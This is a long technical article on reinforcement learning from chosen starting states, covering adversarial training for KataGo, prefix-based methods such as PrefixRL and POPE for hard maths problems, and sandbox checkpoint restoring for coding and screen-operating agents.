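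The defence steps took 282 GPU-days in total and the attack steps 5,114, about 18 times as many. Each game also starts on an empty board, so KataGo has to play through the adversary's preparations every time. In the game described earlier, those preparations took 188 moves, but a seeded game can begin just before the decisive mistake. Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that playing against the adversary is less sample-efficient than using hand-picked positions, but it needs no knowledge of Go and is easier to scale.

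Training against an adversary may have another advantage. In a seeded game, both sides use the same network, so at first neither detects that the ring is in danger, and the result exposes the mistake only if one side happens to capture the ring. A trained adversary has learned to make that capture, and it does so from positions that KataGo's own play leads to.

Each new KataGo network quickly learned to win over 95% of games at 256 visits against the adversary it had trained against. The last network also beat all the earlier adversaries, but at 4,096 visits it lost 59% of games to the final adversary, which it had not trained against. Two newly trained adversaries that had never played the intermediate networks won most games at 512 visits but very few at 4,096. One of them used less than 5% as much computation as the defended network.

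At equal visits, these results look somewhat better than those of the seeded May 2024 network, which lost 75% of games at 4,096 visits. But the comparison is weak because the networks have different designs and the adversaries had different amounts of training. Iterated training also made KataGo slightly weaker at ordinary Go. With 4,096 visits each, the final network lost 66% of games to the network it started from.

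### Why new variants keep working

Perhaps KataGo hasn't played enough seeded games. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more of this training could make attacks take too much compute to find. Iterated training raised the share of games against an attack from a few tenths of a percent to 18% and still failed, but it was also much shorter, so by a rough estimate the two methods gave KataGo a similar amount of practice. KataGo's main training used about 18,400 GPU-days between December 2022 and May 2024. If 0.3% of that went to seeded games, they used about 55 GPU-days. Games against an attack took up 18% of iterated training's 282 GPU-days, or about 51. Neither method shows what ten or a hundred times as much practice would do.

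The quick success against known attacks suggests that a lack of variety matters more. A few seeded games are enough to stop one attack, but cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the stones inside it, the number of liberties, the eyes and many other ways. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer argues that these combine into far too many cases for ordinary self-play to cover, and that an adversary settles on one or two weaknesses without looking for the rest. Nine rounds of iterated training therefore supplied only a handful of variants, all of them cyclic. In three of those rounds, the adversary never became good at beating KataGo when KataGo used more than a little search, so KataGo had little to learn from in the next defence step.

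Forgetting is a less likely cause. A commenter on *Go has been un-solved* imagined KataGo learning to avoid rings in one corner, then losing that skill while learning about another. In the experiment by Tseng and colleagues, KataGo still trained on games from every earlier round and continued to beat the old adversaries.

Variety matters so much because the network doesn't learn a general rule. To a human, the variants differ only slightly, and someone who can defend against one can almost certainly defend against the others. The network's failure to generalize in this way points to a problem with how it represents groups. Wang and colleagues found a few channels in layer 26 whose activity changed when they broke a ring. Training on seeded positions changed the same channels in a similar way, so the seeded network had evidently learned something about rings, but not enough to handle new ones.

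To test whether convolution causes the weakness, Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer, whose layers can connect distant points on the board directly. It reached the level of top human players but lost 78% of games at 65,536 visits to an adversary retrained against it. It also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original adversary, which had never played against a transformer. Convolution is therefore not necessary for the weakness, and Tseng and colleagues instead suspect self-play itself, because playing an opponent that reasons identically does little to encourage exploration.

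However, their experiment doesn't show whether a transformer would learn more from seeded games, because the transformer trained without any. Another result suggests that the type of network does have some effect. ResTNet, which combines convolutional and transformer layers, cut an adversary's success rate from 70% to 24% and reduced the error in recognising circular patterns by more than half (*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, 2024).

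In the Go Magic interview, Wu says that KataGo now judges the vast majority of the known problem positions correctly, but he considers the underlying problem unsolved. Adding examples by hand works for most cases but will always miss some.

KataGo itself switched to transformers in 2026. Version 1.17.0 added support for them in July, the main training run began using them for self-play in August, and by autumn KataGo's strongest network was a transformer. KataGo's website reports the new networks' playing strength but no tests against cyclic attacks, and strength is a poor guide to how well a network resists them. The vision transformer of Tseng and colleagues became more vulnerable to the original adversary as it got stronger during training.

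## PrefixRL and related methods: language models that start from partial solutions

A language model can start partway through a maths problem as easily as KataGo can start from a chosen position. Its state is the problem plus every token (a word or part of a word) it has generated so far. If a trainer pastes in the first 3,000 tokens of a solution, the model is in the same state as if it had generated them itself. Processing this prefix is much quicker than generating it because the model can process all the tokens at once.

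Researchers mainly use these resets for problems that a model almost never solves from the beginning, because it learns very little from them with the usual training method.

### Why groups of failures teach nothing

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) and its close relatives score a group of attempts at the same problem, then make attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. A correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. If one of eight attempts succeeds, its advantage over the average is 7/8 and each failure gets −1/8. If all eight fail or all eight succeed, every score equals the average, so the group contributes nothing to the update.

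When each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight attempts contains both successes and failures with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸ − p⁸. The number of ways to pair a success with a failure roughly measures how much the model can learn from the group, and it averages 56p(1 − p).

| Success rate per attempt | Groups with at least one success | Groups with both outcomes | Average number of pairs |
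|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% | 0.6 |
| 10% | 57% | 57% | 5 |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% | 14 |
| 90% | almost 100% | 57% | 5 |

Larger groups help only slowly. At a success rate of 0.1%, even 64 attempts contain a success just 6% of the time.

In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) tried several other remedies on problems that their model had failed 128 times in a row. Adding a bonus for less predictable text and loosening the limit on update size both made the output increasingly random, without making many more problems solvable. Rewarding the model for succeeding at least once per group of attempts did worse than ordinary training.

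Adding easier problems, in the hope that the skills would carry over, made the model worse at hard ones. It solved 256 hard problems in 13.6% of attempts after training on them alone, but in 2.2% after training on them mixed with 1,000 easy ones. Qu and colleagues attribute this to ray interference, in which training keeps improving performance on problems that already earn reward and holds back progress on the rest.

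A prefix raises the model's success rate. Setlur and colleagues measured this on five problems, using increasingly long prefixes of a correct solution. Accuracy stayed near zero until the prefix included a key step, such as the theorem to apply, and then jumped.

### How PrefixRL works

Setlur and colleagues introduced their method, PrefixRL, in January 2026. It has four steps:

1. For each hard problem, sample solutions from the initial model until one reaches the correct answer, and store that one.
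2. Cut the stored solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length. This gives three prefixed versions of the problem.
3. Train on the prefixed versions and the original problem together, scoring only the final answer.
4. Leave the prefix tokens out of the update.

The stored solutions can also come from earlier training runs or from a different model. With 1,000 problems, the training set has 3,000 prefixed versions and 1,000 originals. The objective is simply the sum of the expected rewards:

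(sum over prefixed problems of the success rate) + (sum over original problems of the success rate).

Unlike the backward algorithm, PrefixRL keeps its starting points fixed during training. It relies on what the model learns from the prefixed problems carrying over to the originals.

Step 4, masking, matters because the model being trained might almost never write the tokens in the prefix. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is one way to learn from such tokens. It trains the model to imitate the stored solutions before reinforcement learning begins. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, SFT made the model far too certain about its next token. Its attempts became so alike that reinforcement learning had little variety to select from, and after about 100 updates the chance of solving a problem at least once in 64 attempts began to fall.

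Another way to use the stored solutions is to include them in reinforcement learning and correct for the fact that a different policy wrote them. The correction multiplies each token's update by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. This ratio can be as small as 0.001, so most of the stored tokens have almost no effect on training. The updates later became erratic and training collapsed. Masking the stored tokens keeps training on-policy, because the update then uses only tokens that the current model has just written.

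### The guarantees and their assumptions

Setlur and colleagues prove that any policy that maximises PrefixRL's objective also maximises the success rate on the original problems. Their theorem assumes that every stored solution is correct and that the policy class contains a policy that writes exactly those solutions with certainty. The result matters because adding easier versions of a problem could, in principle, change which policy is best.

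Each problem appears four times, once in its original form and three times with a prefix, so it can contribute at most 4 to the objective. The policy that writes the stored solutions reaches this maximum on every problem. Any other policy that maximises the objective must therefore reach it too, which means it always solves the original problems.

The second assumption is strong because it requires a single model that can solve every training problem every time. In the earlier example with two indistinguishable states, new starts changed the best policy because no policy could do well in both. The assumption rules out such conflicts. The theorem also covers only exact maximisers, so it doesn't guarantee that a partly trained model has improved on the original problems.

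A second theorem bounds how far the policy falls short of the best one after T updates with N completions each. Up to a constant factor, the shortfall is at most

√(KL(μ‖π₀)/T) + √(log(T|F|/δ)/N).

Here μ is the policy that writes the stored solutions and π₀ is the initial model. KL(μ‖π₀) measures how improbable those solutions are under the initial model, |F| is the number of candidate value functions, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. Quadrupling the number of updates halves the first term. The bound contains no concentrability coefficient because the resets come from an optimal policy's solutions and so cover the states that matter. The bound applies to a variant of PrefixRL that estimates Q-values and draws new cut points throughout training, whereas the version in the experiments does neither.

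According to Setlur and colleagues, the KL term grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts needed to find a correct solution, which would make it about 7 for 1,000 attempts. But this figure applies to a policy that could produce any of the correct solutions the initial model might produce, while the theorem's μ always produces the stored one. If the initial model gives each of that solution's 10,000 tokens a probability of 0.9, the term is about 1,050, and the guarantee is much weaker than the logarithm suggests.

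The paper also constructs a worst case for ordinary training that resembles the chain of twenty states but has H steps. With H = 20, 10,000 attempts from the beginning have less than a 1% chance of earning any reward. PrefixRL needs a number of attempts that grows only polynomially with H. However, the proof gives PrefixRL the correct sequence of actions as its stored solution and doesn't count the attempts needed to find it, so the result measures how much a stored solution helps when one is already available.

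### Results on hard maths problems

The experiments count the compute used to find the solutions. Setlur and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B and a version of Llama-3.1-8B that they had already taught to write long chains of reasoning. The training set was 1,000 competition problems that the Llama model had failed to solve in 512 attempts each. The baselines were ordinary reinforcement learning with up to 64 attempts per problem, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, and two methods that use the stored solutions directly during reinforcement learning.

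PrefixRL reached the same training accuracy as the strongest baseline, SFT followed by reinforcement learning, with about half the total computation, including the sampling needed to collect the solutions. By the end, its accuracy on the training problems, tested without prefixes, was 45 percentage points higher for Llama and 30 points higher for Qwen. Part of the saving comes from the model writing only the remainder of a prefixed solution. An average batch required less than half as many new tokens as in ordinary training.

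The gains carried over to new problems. On the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), Llama's success rate rose from 38.2% to 61.3%, though the paper doesn't specify which model the lower figure belongs to. With equal computation, PrefixRL beat the strongest baseline by 12 points. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than three points, but PrefixRL also led on two other sets of competition problems.

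Solutions written by Qwen worked about as well for training Llama as Llama's own, but Llama's solutions helped Qwen less and took more computation to collect.

### Back-generalisation

PrefixRL normally trains on the original problems too, so improvement on them is expected. Setlur and colleagues therefore ran a version that trained only on prefixed problems. Accuracy rose first for prefixes about as long as those in training, then for shorter ones, and eventually for problems with no prefix. They call this back-generalisation.

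A table of Q-values couldn't improve in this way, because training from the middle of a solution would leave its entries for the beginning unchanged. The training would help only if the model happened to generate the same prefix itself, which is extremely unlikely for a prefix of several thousand tokens. In a neural network, updates at later states also change what the model does at the beginning.

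To see what carries over to attempts without a prefix, Setlur and colleagues tracked how often certain theorems appeared in the model's answers to individual problems. On one problem, more than half of the prefixes mentioned the Erdős–Gallai theorem, and the model initially used it in about 90% of its continuations. Its use fell steadily during training, while a different approach, initially present in less than 2% of continuations, became more common. The same changes appeared in attempts without a prefix. So the model could abandon a poor strategy even when the prefix suggested it, and it wasn't just memorising the stored solution.

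Another experiment used a different problem and its full solution as the prefix. The model trained on a problem about scheduling games between 30 teams, with a solved problem about friendships among 300 people as the prefix. Both problems come down to giving every member of a network the same number of connections. After training, the model solved the games problem within four attempts 63% of the time and the friendship problem 60% of the time, although it had never trained on answering the friendship problem. Ordinary training on the games problem alone reached 18% on that problem and helped little with the other. When the two problems were unrelated, the prefix made no clear difference. These results come from only three problems.

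Back-generalisation weakens when all the prefixes are long. Training Llama only on the last part of its own solutions still improved its performance on the original problems, but this took many more updates. When the long prefixes came from Qwen, the improvement was still small after 800 updates. A model that practises only the end of an unfamiliar solution gets little practice at anything resembling the beginning.

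Qu and colleagues propose an explanation for the transfer. Reasoning models often restate the problem, check earlier steps, and go back and try something else. An attempt that starts halfway through a solution can therefore return to a situation much like the beginning, and the model learns from what it does there. If so, preventing the model from going back should reduce the transfer. They tested this by telling the model not to repeat, paraphrase or refer to any part of the prefix. After training with this instruction, it solved more problems when it had a prefix and fewer when it didn't. The instruction may have changed other aspects of the model's writing, but this is the most direct test of the explanation so far.

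### How long the prefix should be

PrefixRL cuts each solution at a random point within a fixed range. Privileged On-Policy Exploration (POPE), the method of Qu and colleagues, instead takes a solution from an oracle, usually a person, and tests several evenly spaced prefixes of it on the initial model. It keeps the shortest prefix that leads to at least one success. If none does, it uses a random prefix shorter than a quarter of the solution. Half of the hard problems in the training mixture then come with their prefix and an instruction to build on it, and the other half come without.

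After POPE training, Qwen3-4B solved 42.5% of the hard problems at least once in 16 unaided attempts, compared with 32.9% after ordinary training on the same problems. Imitating the full human solutions reduced the figure to 12.4%, so solutions that are poor examples to imitate can still be good starting points. POPE also prevented most of the damage from mixing 1,000 easy problems into the training set. With the easy problems included, the success rate per attempt on the hard problems was 14.0% with POPE and 2.2% without guidance.

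A prefix that suits the model at first can make the problem too easy as the model improves. If the success rate rises from 50% to 95%, about two-thirds of the model's groups of eight attempts contain only successes and provide no training signal. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (Beliaev, July 2026) presents AdaPrefix-GRPO, which keeps adjusting the prefix length to hold the success rate near 50%.

The method controls a single number, the share of the solution that the model receives on an average problem. Every ten updates, it draws a line through the two most recent measurements of the model's success rate at different shares, then moves the share towards the value where the line predicts 50% success. Suppose the model succeeded 70% of the time with 60% of the solution, then 65% of the time with 55% of it. The line predicts 50% success with 40% of the solution, but the method limits each change to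 five percentage points, so it next provides 50%. Problems that seemed harder in an initial test get a slightly longer prefix than average, and easier ones get a shorter one. In the last fifth of training, the method shrinks the prefixes to nothing.

Beliaev compared methods on a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with 1,000 hard problems held out from training. With equal training computation, the success rate was 30.1% for GRPO, 36.2% for fixed prefixes in the style of PrefixRL, and 48.2% for AdaPrefix-GRPO. Gradually removing the fixed prefixes raised their success rate only to 38.7%, so most of AdaPrefix-GRPO's gain over fixed prefixes came from adjusting the prefix length. Midway through training, the model with fixed prefixes solved most problems on every attempt but still failed a smaller group every time.

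Avoiding extreme target success rates matters more than choosing an exact one. A target of 12.5% gave 41.9% on the held-out problems and a target of 87.5% gave 43.8%, while results for targets from 37.5% to 62.5% were too close to distinguish. The reported computation excludes the initial difficulty tests, and the reference solutions came from a much stronger model. PrefixRL's modest gain here is compatible with the 45-point advantage in its original paper, which was measured on the training problems and came from a different model, different data and a longer training run.

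### Branching from the model's own attempts

Starting points can also come from an attempt that may be wrong. *First Return, Entropy-Eliciting Explore* (Zheng, Xing and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea of Go-Explore to text. The model first writes a complete attempt. The method then returns to the places where the model was least certain about the next token, and the model writes several new continuations from each one.

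It measures uncertainty by entropy, −Σ p log p, summed over the possible next tokens. If two tokens each have probability 0.5, the entropy is 0.69. If one has probability 0.99 and the other 0.01, it is 0.06. High entropy often marks a real choice, such as which method to try, whereas low entropy may just mean that the next token completes a word.

The success rate of the continuations from each branching point estimates the value of the text up to that point. Training gives these continuations less weight if the value has risen since the previous point and more weight if it has fallen. For example, a rise from 25% to 75% multiplies their advantages by 0.61, and a fall from 75% to 25% multiplies them by 1.65. Zheng and colleagues intend this weighting to keep the model from settling too early on one successful approach.

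On the 2024 AIME, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model reached 40.2% with branching, compared with 34.1% for an improved version of GRPO. A smaller model that already specialised in maths scored 39.1% with either method. The comparison doesn't equalise the computation used for sampling, which differs between partial and full attempts. Branching discards any problem on which all the initial attempts fail, so it can teach the model more about problems it sometimes solves, but unlike a correct prefix, it doesn't provide a first success on the problems it discards.

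### Starting from bad attempts

All the prefixes in PrefixRL and POPE come from solutions that reach the right answer. In *Well Begun, Half Done*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters by giving models the first 15% of their own earlier attempts. Prefixes from correct attempts raised accuracy by up to 20.2%, while prefixes from incorrect attempts lowered it by up to 27.5%. Adding "wait" or "however" after a prefix from an incorrect attempt, to prompt the model to reconsider, recovered at most 9.2%.

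A language model that starts a solution badly can, in principle, write that its approach has failed and start again, as long as it has room left, whereas a robot that has fallen may be unable to get up. Without training, though, models rarely start again. In *Re²*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) found that their initial models did so in only about 0.5% of attempts.

Re² teaches models to do this by starting them from good and bad beginnings alike. For each problem, the model writes eight attempts. The method cuts each one at a random point between 0% and 80% of its length and has the model continue it eight times. Each continuation can either give an answer or abandon the attempt. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. Abandoning the attempt earns an estimate of the chance of success after a fresh start:

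P(correct) × (1 − P(restart)⁵) / (1 − P(restart)).

The probabilities come from the continuations of the other seven beginnings, and the 5 is the maximum number of rounds. If 30% of those continuations are correct and 40% restart, abandoning the attempt earns about 0.49. This is better than continuing from a beginning that succeeds 20% of the time but worse than continuing from one that succeeds 80% of the time, so the model has to learn to tell such beginnings apart.

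After training, models restarted in over 30% of attempts. On AIME 2025, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 21.2% with Re² and 8.6% with DAPO, a variant of GRPO that skips groups with no learning signal. The two methods generated similar amounts of text in training, but a Re² model can generate more at test time because it tries again whenever it gives up. When Wang and colleagues gave both models the same number of samples and took the most common answer, Re² did better only above 64 samples. With few samples it could do worse because many samples ended in a restart instead of an answer.

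### Wrong and uninformative prefixes

PrefixRL checks only the final answer of a stored solution, so its prefixes can still contain errors or a poor choice of method. The consistency theorem still applies, since it requires only that the full solution ends correctly. The Erdős–Gallai example suggests that training can correct a poor choice of method. But if the model never succeeds from a prefix, that prefix produces no learning signal, just like a problem that is too hard. Safety training can start from deliberately unsafe prefixes and reward the model for recovering from them.

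A prefix that doesn't help leaves the problem as hard as before. Setlur and colleagues argue that in the worst case this amounts to ordinary training, and their experiment with unrelated problems supports this. The model still uses some extra computation to read the prefix in every attempt. A prefix that contains nearly the whole solution is no better, because the model then succeeds almost every time, and in the few groups it learns from, it practises only the last steps.

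### New abilities or faster learning

PrefixRL's solutions come from the initial model, so that model could already solve every training problem at least occasionally. In this setting, the method makes rare successes common. Strictly speaking, this is faster learning, but the practical difference is large because few users would sample a model a thousand times and most couldn't tell which answer was right.

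A run of failures also doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds in 0.5% of attempts still fails 128 times in a row about half the time. Qu and colleagues selected problems that the initial model had failed 128 times in a row, and when they tested it on them again, it solved 7.4% within 16 attempts.

There is some evidence of a broader improvement. Beliaev found that the success rate within 16 attempts on the held-out problems was 32.8% for the initial model, 35.1% after GRPO and 56.3% after AdaPrefix-GRPO. This rate wouldn't rise if training only made the model more consistent on problems it could already solve within 16 attempts. PrefixRL's lead over its baselines on AIME 2025 also grew with the number of attempts, reaching 28 points at 64. The models never received a prefix for any of these problems, so the improvement must come from generalisation. The initial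 models might still have solved many of the same problems with thousands of attempts.

The gains have limits. Within 16 attempts, Beliaev's trained model solved only about 22% of the problems that the initial model had failed in all 16 of its attempts. Wang and colleagues found that neither DAPO nor Re² could teach a model to solve problems it had never solved before training. On these problems, a model trained with Re² usually kept restarting, whereas one trained with DAPO gave a wrong answer.

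Model size may also matter. AdaPrefix-GRPO's advantage over GRPO was 22 points for a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and 9 points for one with 4 billion. None of these experiments used a model with more than 32 billion parameters, and nearly all the training problems were maths problems whose answers a program can check. Qu and colleagues expect that prefixes won't be enough when a model lacks the knowledge a problem requires. In that case the model may have to learn from the text of the solution, which masking prevents.

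## Software agents restarted from saved environment states

PrefixRL can start a model partway through a maths solution because the text is the whole state. An agent that edits files or operates a screen also changes a machine, usually a sandbox, which is an isolated computer set up for one attempt. Suppose a trainer pastes in the first 30 turns of a coding session but provides a fresh sandbox. In the conversation, the agent has installed a package and fixed one of two bugs, but the sandbox has neither the package nor the fix. The agent's next command may fail for a reason the conversation doesn't explain.

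### Matching the conversation to the machine

*Belayer* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's state into the conversation, the files and the running processes. A saved state must capture all three at the same moment, between two actions. Common tools save only part of this. A log keeps the conversation, and the version-control program git keeps committed source code but not installed packages. A disk snapshot misses whatever is in memory.

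A mismatch can also corrupt the training signal. In one of Zhou and colleagues' examples, an infrastructure fault produces an out-of-memory error, which appears in the conversation like any other output. The model treats the error as part of the task and changes its next action, so it never finds the real bug. If the attempt then fails, GRPO makes all its actions less likely, including sound ones from before the fault. Longer attempts are more likely to include such a fault. When Zhou and colleagues injected faults at a rate of 0.5%, about 9% of attempts were affected.

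Graviet and Shah (2026), in *Returning to Development States*, built a task to measure how an incomplete restore affects agents' success. Part of the progress was stored in a database outside the project's folder. New agents solved the task in none of five attempts from a clean start, none of five with only the saved code changes, and four of five with a full snapshot. In the failed snapshot attempt, the database was present, but the agent didn't notice that one step remained.

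### How SPROUT saves and restores a turn

*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a coding agent on attempts that branch from earlier ones. Each attempt runs in its own microVM, a lightweight virtual machine. A turn is one message from the model and all the commands in it. After every turn, SPROUT saves all changes made to the disk and the conversation so far. It doesn't allow branches in the middle of a turn, because the model has already written the remaining commands.

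SPROUT saves the virtual machine's disk but not its memory. It waits for each command to finish and forbids background processes, so nothing the agent started is still running when the turn ends. To restore a turn, it boots a fresh virtual machine from the saved disk and gives the model the matching conversation. Each branch writes its changes to a separate layer, so several branches can share a checkpoint without affecting one another.

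For each training task, SPROUT collects eight attempts:

1. Make two independent attempts from the ordinary start and run the task's tests on both.
2. If at least one passes, choose a checkpoint in each attempt and let the model continue three times from each.
3. If both fail, have the model review the attempts and the test results, then choose checkpoints and write a corrective first turn for each of the six branches.
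4. Test the branches and update the model.

The model being trained does the reviewing, so the corrections don't depend on a stronger model. A judge rejects corrective turns that mention hidden tests or other branches.

When both original attempts fail, a successful branch gets an advantage of 1 and a failed branch gets 0. The original attempts' advantages are still normalized using the whole group's rewards. If two of the six branches succeed, the average reward across all eight attempts is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each original attempt gets an advantage of (0 − 0.25)/0.43, or about −0.58.

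PrefixRL masks its prefixes, but SPROUT sometimes trains on the turns a branch inherits. If every original attempt failed, SPROUT trains on both the inherited and new turns of the first successful branch from each attempt. Later successful branches omit the turns they share with the first, which avoids rewarding the same work repeatedly. If at least one original attempt passed, the branches contribute only their new turns.

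This training is partly off-policy because the model writes the corrective turns with help from test results that the training data leave out. Liu and colleagues intend this to teach the model to make similar corrections without that help. But if the visible conversation doesn't support a correction, the model may learn to guess.

### SPROUT's results and the role of feedback

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on 2,115 software tasks and compared SPROUT with GRPO, which used eight independent attempts per task. They tested the models on 51 hard tasks from SWE-bench Pro v2, 113 long engineering tasks from DeepSWE and 89 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.1. The table gives success rates in per cent:

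| Training | SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard | DeepSWE | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.7 | 37.2 | 49.4 | – |
| GRPO | 74.5 | 33.6 | 39.3 | 3.77 |
| SPROUT | 84.3 | 40.7 | 64.0 | 2.28 |

GRPO made the model worse on two of the three benchmarks. SPROUT's 24.7-point lead over GRPO on Terminal-Bench therefore combines SPROUT's 14.6-point gain over the untrained model with GRPO's 10.1-point loss. On DeepSWE, SPROUT solved only about four more tasks than the untrained model. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between training runs, so a difference that small could be due to chance.

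These results don't show how much the restored states contributed, because SPROUT also changes the first turn of some branches and the scoring. An experiment without training separates some of these factors. GPT-5.6 Luna made one attempt at each DeepSWE task and up to seven branches from each failed attempt. The first attempts solved 46.0% of the tasks, and branching raised the total to 85.8%. Without the corrective turns, the total was 49.6%. The total was 53.1% when the reviewer knew that an attempt had failed but couldn't see the test details. Returning to a checkpoint evidently helped little unless the agent also got good advice about what to do differently.

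Running branches one at a time also worked better than planning them together, because each new plan could use the results of the previous branch. With a limit of eight branches, the sequential approach solved 91.2% of the tasks and the simultaneous approach solved 76.1%. Four fresh attempts solved 68.1% and used more than twice as many tokens as the standard version of SPROUT, but they received no feedback from the tests.

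Graviet and Shah found that branching from saved snapshots can work less well than starting again. With a budget of a million tokens per trial, Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in 17 of 25 trials with fresh attempts and 6 with branching. Their method chose snapshots using rough signs of progress, such as file edits. It also restored the machine without the conversation, so each new agent had to work out what the previous one had been doing. One of these agents used about 190,000 tokens, compared with 90,000 for a successful fresh attempt. The snapshots also preserved mistakes, and agents often kept editing around a wrong solution instead of reconsidering it.

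### Checkpoints for screen-operating agents

Chai, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Where to Learn and How Far to Roll Out*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to operate graphical interfaces on two task collections, MobileGym and CUA-Gym-Hub. They took their checkpoints from successful attempts by two stronger models, Qwen3.8-Max and GPT-6 Astra, which reached screens that the smaller model would rarely reach on its own.

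Some of an application's state may exist only in the browser's memory, so Chai and colleagues save running processes as well as files. Restoring a checkpoint took 2.97 seconds in MobileGym, compared with 15.7 seconds to replay ten steps. In CUA-Gym-Hub, the times were 3.21 and 11.3 seconds. If replay time is proportional to the number of steps, restoring is faster than replaying two or more steps in MobileGym and three or more in CUA-Gym-Hub. Replay can also go wrong when a page loads more slowly than it did the first time.

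To choose where to train, the method samples eight actions from the model at each saved state and measures how often they disagree:

D = 1 − Σ nⱼ(nⱼ − 1) / (8 × 7),

where nⱼ is the number of samples that chose action j. This is the probability that two different samples chose different actions. The method keeps states with D above 0.45. A split of six to two gives 0.43 and is too low, while five to three gives 0.54. Unlike a rule based on rewards, this one can select a state where all eight actions are wrong but the model is undecided.

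The measure counts all typing actions as the same, whatever the text, so it can't detect uncertainty about what to type. In the first stage of training, the model practises single actions at the selected states and earns a reward of 1 if its action matches the expert's under the same rule, so it can earn full reward for typing the wrong words.

The second stage moves to longer attempts. Four attempts from the beginning of each task determine what happens next:

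- If none succeeds, the model continues to practise single actions.
- If one, two or three succeed, it starts from the last selected state and continues to the end of the task. As its success rate rises, the start moves back one selected state at a time, much as in the backward algorithm.
- If all four succeed, it makes only two full attempts per round, and the method updates the model if their outcomes differ.

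The table gives average success rates in per cent over four attempts per task, all from the ordinary start:

| Training | MobileGym, training tasks | MobileGym, new tasks | CUA-Gym-Hub, training tasks | CUA-Gym-Hub, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 40.8 | 52.8 | 47.1 |
| Imitating the experts | 81.9 | 48.2 | 70.0 | 50.8 |
| GRPO | 56.3 | 47.7 | 61.9 | 45.8 |
| Single actions, then GRPO | 62.7 | 49.6 | 65.6 | 53.3 |
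| Full method | 63.9 | 50.2 | 70.0 | 57.9 |

The full method took 56% to 61% fewer interaction steps than GRPO, counting only the model's training attempts and not the experts' work. On new MobileGym tasks, the method beat imitation by only two points, despite far lower scores on the training tasks. Its advantage on new tasks was clearer in CUA-Gym-Hub, although that test has only 60 tasks.

### What restoring costs and what it leaves out

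Checkpoints slow down training by an amount that depends on how often a system takes them and where it stores them. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues with a 1% chance of a crash at each step, saving files and processes after every action lengthened the run by 277% on a hard disk and 12.5% on a solid-state drive. These figures fell to 21.6% and 2.1% when the system saved only if the expected benefit outweighed the delay, and did so while the model generated its next message.

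SPROUT's checkpoints are simpler because they omit processes, but this rules out tasks in which a process has to keep running between turns, such as a debugging session or a web server that the agent starts and then tests. *TenonAgent* (2026) lists similar conditions for rebuilding a sandbox from its disk, including that there are no open network connections, interactive shells or live interpreters.

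Saving processes removes some of these restrictions, but not the ones that involve other machines. Chai and colleagues close existing network connections when they restore a checkpoint, so that each branch can open new ones. Zhou and colleagues exclude remote services, shared folders and hardware devices from their guarantee. Restoring a sandbox doesn't unsend an email or cancel a payment, and a second branch might send the email or make the payment again. Tasks that depend on live websites, real accounts or a shared cloud database are therefore unsuitable for training unless the service is simulated inside the sandbox. Some local state is also hard to restore. *OS-Wizard* (2026) reports using a different virtual desktop because the state of one type of virtual graphics card could not be reliably restored.

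Even a perfect restore doesn't guarantee the same results, because tests can depend on the time zone, the order in which they run or a remote server. In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the correct solution to each candidate task three times and dropped tasks whose test results varied. This removed 6.8% of the tasks from one source and 9.4% from another.

Zhou and colleagues tested their restore method by crashing sandboxes at random moments. In all 593 crashes that interrupted a run, the recovered run ended with the same files and program state as an undisturbed one. The test used only three artificial six-action sequences, so it is weaker evidence for complex applications. Chai and colleagues compared screens and test results before and after a restore, but acknowledged that this can't prove the two states are equivalent.

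### More situations or more practice

SPROUT and the method of Chai and colleagues start episodes from states that the agent or an expert has already visited. Neither method has an exploration phase like Explore-Go's. Starting from successful branches or expert checkpoints gives the agent practice in late stages of a task that it would otherwise seldom reach, but adds less coverage of unrelated situations.

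Other results suggest that much of the benefit comes from concentrating on a few decisions. *Branching Policy Optimization* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) restored sandboxes at several steps of an attempt and compared the outcomes of different actions from there. In a simulated online shop, the success rate was 67.8% with branches where the model was most uncertain, 65.2% with evenly spaced branches, 64.5% with random branches, and 60.8% with branches where the model was least uncertain.

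In the clearest case, a method by Li and colleagues returns to as many as four uncertain decisions in an attempt, tries another action at each and continues to the end. The original action's advantage is the reward from its attempt minus the reward from the alternative attempt. If the original succeeds and the alternative fails, the action gets 1; if both succeed or both fail, it gets 0. The model never trains on the alternative attempts themselves, so the method doesn't directly add new situations to the training data. The model still scored 41.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 36.7% for GRPO with equal training time. In a smaller experiment, its lead over GRPO disappeared when the overhead of saving, restoring and replaying rose somewhere between twofold and fourfold.

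Chai and colleagues compared training on selected states with training on every state in the expert attempts, using only single actions. In MobileGym, agents trained on the selected states scored 48.8% on new tasks with 8,200 samples, while those trained on all states scored 50.0% with 38,400. In CUA-Gym-Hub, where both used similar numbers of samples, agents trained on the selected states scored 52.1% on new tasks and those trained on all states scored 47.1%.

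### Unfamiliar tasks and software

SPROUT's test benchmarks are separate from its training set, and Terminal-Bench covers a broader range of work than fixing code, so the gain there is some evidence of transfer. Chai and colleagues test on new tasks from the same collections they train on, split by task rather than by application, so an agent may have already trained on the software it is tested on. They also made their MobileGym split from the official test set because the official training tasks were too different, so they did not attempt the harder transfer from those tasks to the test set.

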